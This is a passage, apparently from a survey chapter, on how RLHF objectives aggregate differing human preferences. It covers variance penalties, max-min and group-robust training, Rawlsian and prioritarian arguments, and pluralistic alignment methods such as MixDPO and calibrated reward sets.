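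Another answer is semivariance, which counts only deviations below some reference level. If that level is the mean, the problem can remain. B's downside deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 2^2}\approx1.41$, so a multiplier of 1.5 gives it 4.88, still below A. Raising the 9s would raise the mean and leave the 5s further below it. A multiplier of at most 1 avoids the problem for any number of raters. Measuring from a fixed target also avoids it. With a target of 5, B has no downside deviation and scores its full 7. But a fixed target means little for reward scores whose zero point differs from prompt to prompt.

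The entropic form gives every score a positive weight, so raising a score never lowers the total. At $\beta=1$, B gets 5.68 and A gets 5. RVPO's soft minimum also has this property, but the explicit variance penalty that Montero and colleagues tested against it does not. With their coefficient of 1, improving any objective that is more than half a point above the response's average lowers the total. However, the explicit penalty did as well as the soft minimum at 7B and did worse only at the other two model sizes.

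DARC's tie-breaking rule reintroduces a milder form of the problem. Suppose five raters all give response A a 5, while four of them give response B a 5 and the fifth gives it a 9. At the method's default settings, the entropic values are 5 for A and 5.22 for B, close enough to count as a tie. The rule then picks A because its scores have no spread, although no rater scores B lower and B's mean is 0.8 points higher.

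The standard deviation has a better defence if the scores are noisy estimates of quality. A 9 from an unreliable judge may not be a real 9, and then B may not be better than A at all. Zou and colleagues show that, with high probability, the true mean of every response in a pool of $K$ is at least

$$\hat\mu-c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

minus a further term that is the same for all of them. Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ come from $n$ ratings, $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. Choosing the response with the highest guaranteed mean therefore involves a penalty on the standard deviation, but one that shrinks as ratings accumulate. A hundred times as many ratings make it ten times smaller. A fixed penalty of 1.5 standard deviations equals three standard errors of the mean with four raters and fifteen with a hundred, far more than doubt about the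 mean could justify.

### Agreement and blandness

People may also agree about a response because there is nothing in it to object to. Suppose five readers each give a safe poem a 7, while three give an unusual one a 10 and two give it a 4. The unusual poem has the higher mean, 7.6, but at $\beta=1$ its entropic value is only 4.9, below the safe poem's 7. Switching to the entropic form doesn't help here, because neither poem dominates the other.

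The harm is greater when some raters are mistaken. Suppose five raters give a correct but unwelcome answer 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2, and an evasive answer gets 6 from all five. The correct answer has a slightly higher mean but a much lower entropic value. Penalising disagreement then lets a minority who dislike the correct answer block it.

The human ratings give some evidence against this worry. DARC's mean rating rose most on the prompts where raters had disagreed most, so its less divisive responses weren't just duller compromises. In another of the paper's examples, it replaced a correct but long-winded explanation of matrix algebra with a short one. Four of the five raters scored the short one the same or higher, and the one who scored it lower had praised the detail in the long one.

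But Zou and colleagues' raters followed a common rubric and practised on shared examples, with feedback to make their interpretations more alike. One of them marked down the forceful answer about the ATF because it "violates neutrality expectations for sensitive political content". That rater was applying a standard for how a chatbot should behave, not giving a user's own reaction. Raters who judge one response at a time also can't notice that a model has become equally cautious about everything. A user who prefers direct answers would find every answer slightly too cautious.

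## The case for protecting the people served worst

Penalising disagreement gives weight to anyone who dislikes a response, even someone the model usually serves very well. An alternative is to give priority to the people who get the worst results from the model overall, rather than to those who dislike a particular response.

An average can hide the people served worst if they are few. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The program would be faster but would wrongly reject more claims. On average, participants accepted 2.4 percentage points less accuracy for each week saved. The fifth of participants who claimed welfare themselves were more averse to the program at all 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. A developer who followed the average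 would mostly be following the preferences of people who were not claiming welfare.

### Rawls and the prioritarians

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, class or abilities. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only if positions were open to everyone and the inequalities were "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes him. This last condition is the difference principle, and the max-min objective is its usual mathematical form.

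John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports a weighted sum of utilities, expected people behind the veil to maximise the total instead. Rawls's prediction assumes more caution than Harsanyi's, and *Cultural theory and political philosophy* traces it to pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity. Lara Buchak, who developed risk-weighted expected utility, takes a position between them. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) explains that Rawls's parties consider only the worst position, while Buchak's consider every position along with their attitudes to risk. Buchak's parties choose a sum in which each person's weight depends on their rank, which is the spectral formula applied to people instead of outcomes.

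Prioritarianism, a view associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Overall value is $\sum_i g(u_i)$, where $g$ rises ever more slowly as a person's welfare $u_i$ increases. Suppose a developer can either raise one group from 1 to 2 or raise another from 5 to 9. Under max-min, it is better to help the first group. With $g(u)=\sqrt{u}$, the gains are worth 0.41 and 0.76, so it is better to help the second. With $g(u)=-1/u$, they are worth 0.50 and 0.09, so it is better to help the first. These two functions rank outcomes in the same way as the power means with $p=\tfrac12$ and $p=-1$. By choosing $g$, a prioritarian can therefore set any degree of priority between the average and max-min.

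Neither view applies neatly to chatbots. Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and scholars disagree about whether that includes private companies. He also used "least advantaged" to mean people with poor prospects in life, whereas max-min training favours the people who score the model's answers lowest. A rich user with unusual tastes may be served worse than a poor user with common ones, and max-min training would then favour the rich user, contrary to Rawls's intent.

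### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested Rawls's prediction in five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant was grouped with three computer programs and earned a bonus for each tree they harvested. In most of the studies, participants believed the programs were people. Some fields had many more trees than others.

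The participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. A rule to collect as many trees as possible sent it to the dense fields, and a rule to help the "most disadvantaged" players sent it to the sparse ones. Participants in the control condition knew which field was theirs before choosing, while those behind the veil found out only afterwards. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, divided by the same odds in the control condition.

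| Study | Variation | Participants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the task | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Same task, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

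The two large studies suggest that the veil roughly doubles the odds that people choose to help the disadvantaged. It also made those who chose this rule more likely to keep it. In study 2, participants chose again for a hypothetical second round in a random field. Among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, about 30% kept their rule in either condition.

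Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drove these choices more than fear of ending up in a bad field. In study 1, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. But participants explained themselves after choosing, and people who have just chosen to help the disadvantaged are likely to call their choice fair. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) used a better test, comparing how people divide wealth behind the veil with how they choose investments that carry the same personal risk. It also found that their social preferences were independent of their risk preferences.

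Study 5 doesn't fit the theory well. The veil had no significant effect when participants saw charts of what each rule would do but no verbal descriptions. The researchers suggest that people need words to reason morally. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have hinted at the right answer. With 235 participants, the study may have missed a smaller effect.

Participants had only two rules to choose from, so nobody could ask for a decent minimum and then the largest possible harvest. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's earlier experiments on income included a rule of that kind, and it was the favourite. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the income experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents favoured the same rule, even more uniformly than people had, but their choices depended on the underlying model and on the language of their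 character descriptions. The human experiments therefore support some priority for the worst-off, but not max-min in particular. In Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI*, the harvesting researchers call their study "only a proof of concept" with a fairly small British sample.

### When one reward serves two groups

Suppose 80% of people choose response A over response B nine times out of ten, while the other 20% choose it one time in ten. A then wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, and a reward model trained on them scores A 1.05 points above B. A model trained only on the majority's choices would score A 2.20 points above B, and one trained only on the minority's would score it 2.20 points below. The pooled model therefore ranks A first, as the majority does, although the minority prefers B. The pooled win rate is 16 percentage points from the majority's and 64 from the minority's,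 because each distance is the 80-point gap between the groups multiplied by the share of people outside the group.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this pattern into a theorem. They first show that

$$\|\phi-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward model, $\phi_u$ for those of a model that fits group $u$, and $\eta_u$ for the group's share of the population. $D$ limits the size of the features that describe a response, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. From this the researchers derive a minimum loss for the group, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The loss is larger for smaller groups and more distinctive preferences.

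They call this an impossibility result, but it applies to more than pooled rewards. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, any single policy, including one trained with max-min, must fall short of the ideal for at least one of them. The theorem adds that pooling puts most of the loss on the minority, and max-min is one way to divide that loss differently.

Max-min training needs a reward model for each group, but developers often don't know who belongs to which group. MaxMin-RLHF infers this from people's choices. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and multiplies the probabilities that each model gives to a person's choices. Suppose one model gives three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.50 and 0.07, so the algorithm assigns the person to the first model's group. It then retrains each model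 on its group's choices and reassigns everyone, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing.

To train the policy, the algorithm estimates each group's expected score and finds the group with the lowest. It makes one update towards that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It then compares the groups again and switches if another group now has the lowest score.

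In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test shows that max-min can recover a preference that ordinary RLHF ignored, but not how it handles preferences that conflict.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing users from three pairs of groups. The clustering method, set to find two groups, sorted every user correctly after four rounds. For one pair, a single reward model trained on data with ten majority users for every minority user predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, applying each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.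 Ratios are majority to minority users.

| Training | Pair 1, majority / minority | Pair 2, majority / minority | Pair 3, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 54.8% / 48.0% | 52.1% / 49.4% | 58.1% / 46.7% |
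| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When the training data favoured the majority 10:1, a single reward left all three minorities preferring the original model. Max-min raised the minorities' win rates by 10 to 15 points over the single reward without lowering the majorities'. But the clustering used equal numbers of users from both groups, so the 1:1 row looks like the fairest comparison. In that row, max-min's advantage for the minorities is only 8, 2 and 3 points, and with 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results therefore give good evidence that unbalanced data harms minorities, but not that max-min serves them better than a single reward trained on balanced data.

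### Shifting weight to the group with the largest loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) protects the worst-served group without training any reward models. It extends DPO, which fits the policy directly to comparisons. The extended method minimises the highest preference loss of any group, $\max_g L_g(\pi)$, where $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons.

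The algorithm gives each group a weight $w_g$. In every round it draws a comparison from one group and increases that group's weight:

$$w_g\;\leftarrow\;w_g\exp\Big(\gamma\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons come from group $g$. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to one and updates the policy in proportion to $w_gN/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups appearing less often.

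Suppose one group supplies 80% of the data and has a loss of 0.5, while another supplies 20% and has a loss of 0.9. The weights start equal and $\gamma$ is 0.1. After ten draws, eight from the large group and two from the small one, the large group's weight is 0.40 and the small group's is 0.60. If the losses never changed, the weights would be 0.02 and 0.98 after a hundred draws.

Because this could sacrifice too much average performance, Ramesh and colleagues also offer a compromise:

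$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ define the average. At $\chi=0$ the policy minimises the average loss, and at $\chi=1$ it minimises only the worst group's loss. With five equally weighted groups and $\chi=0.5$, every group keeps at least 10% of the weight and none gets more than 60%. The researchers leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

The method also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can answer the same question differently for different groups. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent any policy, the best policy under the ordinary objective is also best for the worst-off group, because each group gets its own ideal answers. The group weights matter only when the model is too limited, or training too short, to fit every group well. The method therefore mainly directs more training effort to groups that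 are hard to learn, whereas MaxMin-RLHF has to settle conflicts between groups with a single set of answers.

On artificial data with two groups, the method reduced the worst group's loss whether the groups differed in size, preferences or both. When they differed only in size, simply giving more weight to comparisons from the smaller group came closer to matching the method.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. On average over five runs, the method reduced the worst country's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. It put more weight on two countries that the starting model predicted poorly, which were Egypt and Japan, going by the order in which the paper lists them. Japan supplied the most data of the five, so giving more weight to countries with less data would not have helped it.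 The researchers acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

### Deciding whose preferences to collect

Both methods depend on accurate information about every group. Human judgements are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to predict what a person with a given profile would prefer, and these predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses power-mean welfare to decide which predictions to replace with real answers.

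They measure how well the training data represent person $i$ by $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average expected squared error of that person's labels. A real answer has no error. With a budget for a fixed number of questions, the aim is to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+c)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is the person's weight and $c$ is a positive constant, 0.5 in the experiments. For a given $\rho$, this ranks choices in the same way as the weighted power mean of $U_i+c$ with $p=\rho$. At $\rho=1$ it is an ordinary average, and lower values give more priority to people whom the data represent badly.

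Asking one more question adds approximately

$$\frac{s}{M}\;w_i\;(U_i+c)^{\rho-1}$$

where $s$ is the expected squared error of the current guess and $M$ is the number of comparisons per person. To estimate $s$, the method asks three other language models for their predictions. If the original model is 90% sure that someone prefers A, but the others put the chance at 30% on average, the expected squared error is 0.57. If the others also say 90%, it is 0.09. At $\rho=-5$, an error of the same size counts 1.8 times as much for someone at $U_i=0.77$ as for someone at 0.90.

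The algorithm picks the most valuable question, updates $U_i$ for the person it is put to, and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this gives the highest estimated welfare the budget allows. Each question affects only one person, and each further question to the same person adds less than the last, so picking the largest gain at each step never rules out a better combination.

They also prove a lower bound for the people whom the data represent worst. Let $A$ be the average of $(U_i+c)^\rho$ over equally weighted people, with $\rho<0$. The average of $U_i$ for the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ is then at least

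$$\left(\frac{A-(1-\alpha)(1+c)^\rho}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\rho}-c$$

For a given $A$, the worst-off do worst when everyone else has perfect labels. The bound subtracts the contribution of those perfect labels and attributes the rest of $A$ to the worst-off. If everyone is at 0.90 and $\rho=-5$, the bound for the worst tenth is only 0.58. It can't be higher, because the objective gives the same score to everyone at 0.90 as to nine tenths at 1 and one tenth at 0.58. At $\rho=-5$, large enough gains for other people can still outweigh serious losses for the worst-off.

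A sufficiently negative $\rho$ leads to max-min, and the personal weights then stop mattering. But $\rho$ may have to be very negative. Suppose there are 75 equally weighted people, and the worst-off person is at 0.88 under the best allocation and 0.87 under the next best. The theorem guarantees the max-min choice only when $\rho$ is below about −590.

In tests on synthetic people and preferences, the method replaced a fifth of the guesses with true answers. In the collection of African personas, choosing questions at random gave an average $U_i$ of 85.5% overall and 81.8% for the worst-off tenth. The method gave 90.4% and 87.5% with equal weights and $\rho=1$, which gives the worst-off no special priority. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 raised the figure for the worst-off tenth by less than 0.3 points in each of the four main collections.

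The trained models show the same pattern. In the two collections where the researchers compared four welfare settings, changing the setting moved each measure by at most 0.13 points, while the method's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from finding wrong guesses rather than from the welfare function. The researchers also tried doubling the weight of a random tenth of the people at $\rho=1$. The data then represented those people 9 to 10 points better, but the worst-off tenth did worse.

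### When the worst-off group decides for everyone

Suppose nine groups score the model's answers at 8, while a tenth group scores them at 2 and can't be raised above 2.1. Max-min would lower the other nine groups to 3 to raise the tenth to 2.1. Group-robust preference optimisation has a related problem with people who choose at random. Their average loss can't fall below $\log 2\approx0.69$, so once the other groups' losses are lower than that, the method keeps shifting weight to people whose choices contain nothing to learn.

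Even a milder rule can give a few people a lot of influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) tested a rule that nobody could lose more than 5% of their own best possible result. Almost all of the effects that individuals' participation had on others came from the small set of people for whom this limit was binding.

One remedy is to measure how far each group's score falls below what it would get from the best policy for that group. The tenth group is then only 0.1 points short and loses its priority. Chakraborty and colleagues use this shortfall in their theorem, although their algorithm compares raw scores. Calculating the shortfall requires training a separate policy for every group, which takes a lot of compute. A developer could also limit any one group's weight with $\chi$, or use a power mean that gives the lowest score much less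 weight than the minimum does.

These remedies don't help when a group wants something harmful, as the simulated users did when they gave high ratings to encouragement to take drugs. As with tail training, the developer then needs a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on those users' approval.

Under max-min, even enormous gains for most people also can't justify any loss to the worst-off. Rawls could defend this for the basic rules of a society, where falling below the guaranteed minimum might ruin someone's life, but it is much harder to defend for slightly worse answers from a chatbot. Prioritarians can give the worst-off a great deal of weight and still accept a small loss to them in exchange for large gains to others. With $g(u)=-1/u$, a fall from 2 to 1.99 lowers $g$ by 0.0025, while a rise from 5 to 9 increases it by 0.089.

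The objection critics sometimes raise, that helping the worst-off means dragging everyone else down, applies better to equality as a goal than to max-min or prioritarianism. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases in which constraints meant to make automated decisions fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off. Under max-min and prioritarianism, better-off people may lose something so that others can be helped, but their losses never count as an improvement. Ramesh and colleagues report a narrower gap between countries as a success, but it is good news only because the worst-off country also improved.

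### Finding the groups and comparing them

Max-min protects only groups that someone has defined. In the survey experiment, Ramesh and colleagues treated each country's most popular answer as its preference, so a minority within Egypt had no more protection than under ordinary training. Clustering people by their choices avoids the need for official categories, but the developer must still choose the number of clusters and collect several choices from each person.

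Another option, called distributionally robust optimisation, is to demand good results for every possible group above a certain size. If that size is a tenth of the population, the worst possible group is the tenth of people with the lowest scores. The objective is then CVaR at 10% over people, and nobody has to label any groups.

Protecting the people served worst requires a reliable score for each person. If a developer instead selects the worst tenth of individual comparisons, that tenth will include many in which someone clicked the wrong button. Scores based on a few comparisons per person have a milder version of the same problem. The lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low, so training will focus partly on people whose scores are low by chance.

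Even accurate scores may not be comparable between people. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group and then identifies the group with the lowest expected score. Preference comparisons don't determine each model's zero point, so adding five points to all of one group's scores can change which group counts as worst-off. A sum of utilities ranks policies the same way after such a shift, but it needs everyone's scores to use the same unit.

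Ding and colleagues avoid arbitrary zero points by measuring prediction error, which has the same scale for everyone. But two people with equal errors may have different amounts at stake. One may prefer British spelling, while the other is blind and needs answers that work with a screen reader. Comparisons alone can hide such differences completely. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which every comparison splits evenly, although one response gives higher average welfare than the rest. To learn who has more at stake, developers would have to ask people or observe what happens to them after they use the answers.

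Asking people directly gives them a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. Under max-min, a group that would honestly rate the model at 6 can report a 2, appear to be the worst-off and redirect training towards itself. The temptation is weaker for paid labellers, who may never use the model, than for users who rate its answers to their own questions.

Some voting rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* compared voting rules on preference data from 2,387 people and found that welfare varied less from person to person under the strategyproof rules it tested than under the others. Preventing manipulation and limiting inequality may therefore be compatible. But a smaller spread doesn't guarantee that the people served worst are better off, since it can also come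 from lower welfare at the top.

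## The case for representing the whole range of preferences

The average objective, CVaR, variance penalties and max-min all reduce people's differing views to one number, and training then favours whatever scores highest. Some researchers object to this reduction because they see disagreement as information about what people value, and they want a model to preserve it. This approach is called pluralistic alignment. If a city is split over car-free streets, for example, a model that always argues for one side misrepresents the city's views, whichever objective it was trained on.

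### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible goals for a pluralistic model. **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a specified perspective. **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

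Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

| Form | How the model answers | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | It sets out all three positions in one response | Whether it covers the positions people support |
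| Steerable | Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers from that priority | Whether the answer follows the priority |
| Distributional | It argues for the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of conversations | How closely its proportions match the residents' |

These goals can conflict. A distributional model shows each user only one view, so someone who asks once never learns that other people disagree. An Overton model shows every user the 20% position and may make it look as well supported as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that current models do this poorly. A steerable model asked to answer as a member of a broad group may rely on stereotypes.

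A developer also has to decide whose views the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that picks A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second still picks it half the time overall, so it matches the population as a whole while misrepresenting both groups.

### Why training narrows the answers

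Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model gives the first a slightly higher score. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that a policy that only maximises expected score will always give the first response.

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy softens this effect. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy under that penalty. For one prompt, we differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the total at one:

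$$r(y)-\tau\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\tau}$. Suppose people value two responses equally and the reference policy gives each half the time, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.1 points higher. This error is tiny, equivalent to predicting that 52.5% of people prefer the overrated response instead of 50%. The best policy gives that response 52.5% of the time with $\tau=1$, 73% with $\tau=0.1$ and 99.3% with $\tau=0.02$.

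Real differences grow in the same way. A 60–40 split in preferences corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, which at $\tau=0.1$ becomes a 98–2 split in responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average creates the pressure to narrow, and that the penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing the reward of each outcome by the probability that the policy produces it, so that common outcomes lose their advantage.

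Narrowing can also happen without any error in the reward. If every valid output earns the same reward, the formula's ideal policy keeps valid outputs in their original proportions, but a model may be too simple to represent that policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each token by looking only at the previous one. At $\tau=0.02$, 99.6% of outputs were valid, but the models had lost nearly all their variety. On average, 70% of the probability was misplaced relative to the target distribution, although other bigram policies could have reduced this to 36%. However, one policy that kept more variety by staying much closer to the target produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

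Larger models show the pattern too. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which had only learned to predict text, with versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. On tasks with many valid answers, the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen produced only five or six different valid answers in 100 samples when given a description of the task. On tasks that required adapting to examples, such as predicting one person's survey answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On questions with a known distribution of answers, the average divergence from that distribution (zero is a perfect match) was 0.083 for pretrained models and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones.

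Developers train models to follow instructions in several stages, so these comparisons can't show how much of the narrowing comes from maximising a reward. A second kind of evidence comes from comparing models with people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries.

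### Rewarding variety directly

Xiao and colleagues ask what would have to replace the usual penalty for the policy to reproduce people's preferences. Their target, called preference matching, is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

With two responses, this gives a 60–40 split when people are split 60–40. To find the right replacement, they add an unknown bonus $R(\pi)$ to each response's score. At the best policy, $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)+\lambda=0$. Under the target, $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives

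$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. The remaining objective is the expected score plus the policy's entropy, which is the expected value of $-\log\pi$ and a standard measure of variety.

The ordinary penalty would do the same only if $\tau=1$ and the reference policy gave all responses equally often, which real reference policies don't do. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses but the reference policy gives it only 20% of the time, the trained policy gives it 27% of the time, even at $\tau=1$.

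When Xiao and colleagues tried the entropy bonus on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, it rewarded the model for spreading probability over nonsensical strings, which vastly outnumber sensible ones. Perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference policy and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

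With this change, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. But the Llama responses more than doubled in length, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The policy also became less varied as measured by the reported entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

Matching a reward model has two further problems. First, if everyone wants the correct answer to a sum but raters click the wrong button 10% of the time, a matching policy will give wrong answers 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by requiring a match only where no single answer is correct. Second, the formula counts wordings instead of opinions. If people like coffee and tea equally, but a model can recommend coffee in one way and tea in nine equally good ways, it will recommend tea 90% of the time.

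### Varying the strength of a preference

Ordinary DPO assumes that the same score difference always makes people equally decisive. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let decisiveness vary. If $\Delta$ is the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses and $s$ is the strength of preference, their method minimises the average of

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s)}\big[\sigma(s\,\Delta)\big]$$

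and learns the distribution $p(s)$ along with the policy. It needs no information about who made each choice.

Suppose $s$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. If the model scores one response 2 points above another, the predicted probability that a person chooses the higher-scored response is 86%. With $s$ fixed at the mean of 1.75, it would be 97%. MixDPO therefore assigns a higher probability to someone choosing the lower-scored response, and such a choice changes the model less. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.39, compared with 1.70 for the fixed value.

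This makes training less sensitive to careless choices, but it could also weaken the influence of a minority that firmly wants the opposite. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is. MixDPO also produces a single policy, so it preserves less of the range of preferences than its name suggests.

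The researchers compared it with DPO on three datasets of human preferences, using GPT-4-Turbo to judge how often each trained model beat its starting point. On PRISM, which records the choices of more than 1,500 people with varied backgrounds, Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of the time after DPO, 59.6% with a log-normal distribution for $s$, and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's more uniform helpfulness and harmlessness data, the log-normal version raised the win rate from DPO's 69.3% to 71.7%, but the gamma version lowered it to 58.2%.

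MixDPO also produced larger margins for the choices of most demographic groups in PRISM, and the average margin was larger whether taken over groups or over people. The learned variance of $s$ shrank quickly on the Anthropic data and more slowly on PRISM, as we would expect if it measures heterogeneity. These results are good for the average and for subgroups, but we can't tell from a win rate whether a model still expresses different views.

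### A small set of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with several weighted ones. The set is calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a single model that ranks A first has an error of $0.4^2=0.16$ on that pair. Three equally weighted models, two of which prefer A, have an error of about 0.004.

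A fairly small set is enough for a close approximation. If we draw $k$ people at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 people are enough to keep it to 0.01. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even when there is only one prompt and every pairwise share is known.

They therefore build the set step by step. The first reward model learns the share of annotators who preferred each response. The next learns to correct the first one's errors, the algorithm readjusts the weights, and the process repeats. On four datasets, two to four models had a smaller error than any single fixed ranking could, and the gains tapered off after about six.

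A developer could then train one policy for each reward model. Showing users all the policies' answers, or merging those answers into one, gives a form of Overton pluralism. Letting a user choose a policy gives steerable pluralism, and picking one at random according to the weights gives distributional pluralism. Halpern and colleagues did not train these policies, but they had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, which suggests that the policies would differ too.

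Pairwise comparisons leave much about a population's preferences undetermined. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody likes B best. If all six possible rankings are equally common instead, every pair still splits evenly, but a third of people like B best. A calibrated set could represent either population. To tell the two populations apart, a developer would have to ask people to rank all three responses or pick a favourite.

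Distributional preference learning, another approach to heterogeneity, keeps one model but has it predict a range of scores for each response.

### Learning from many answers at once

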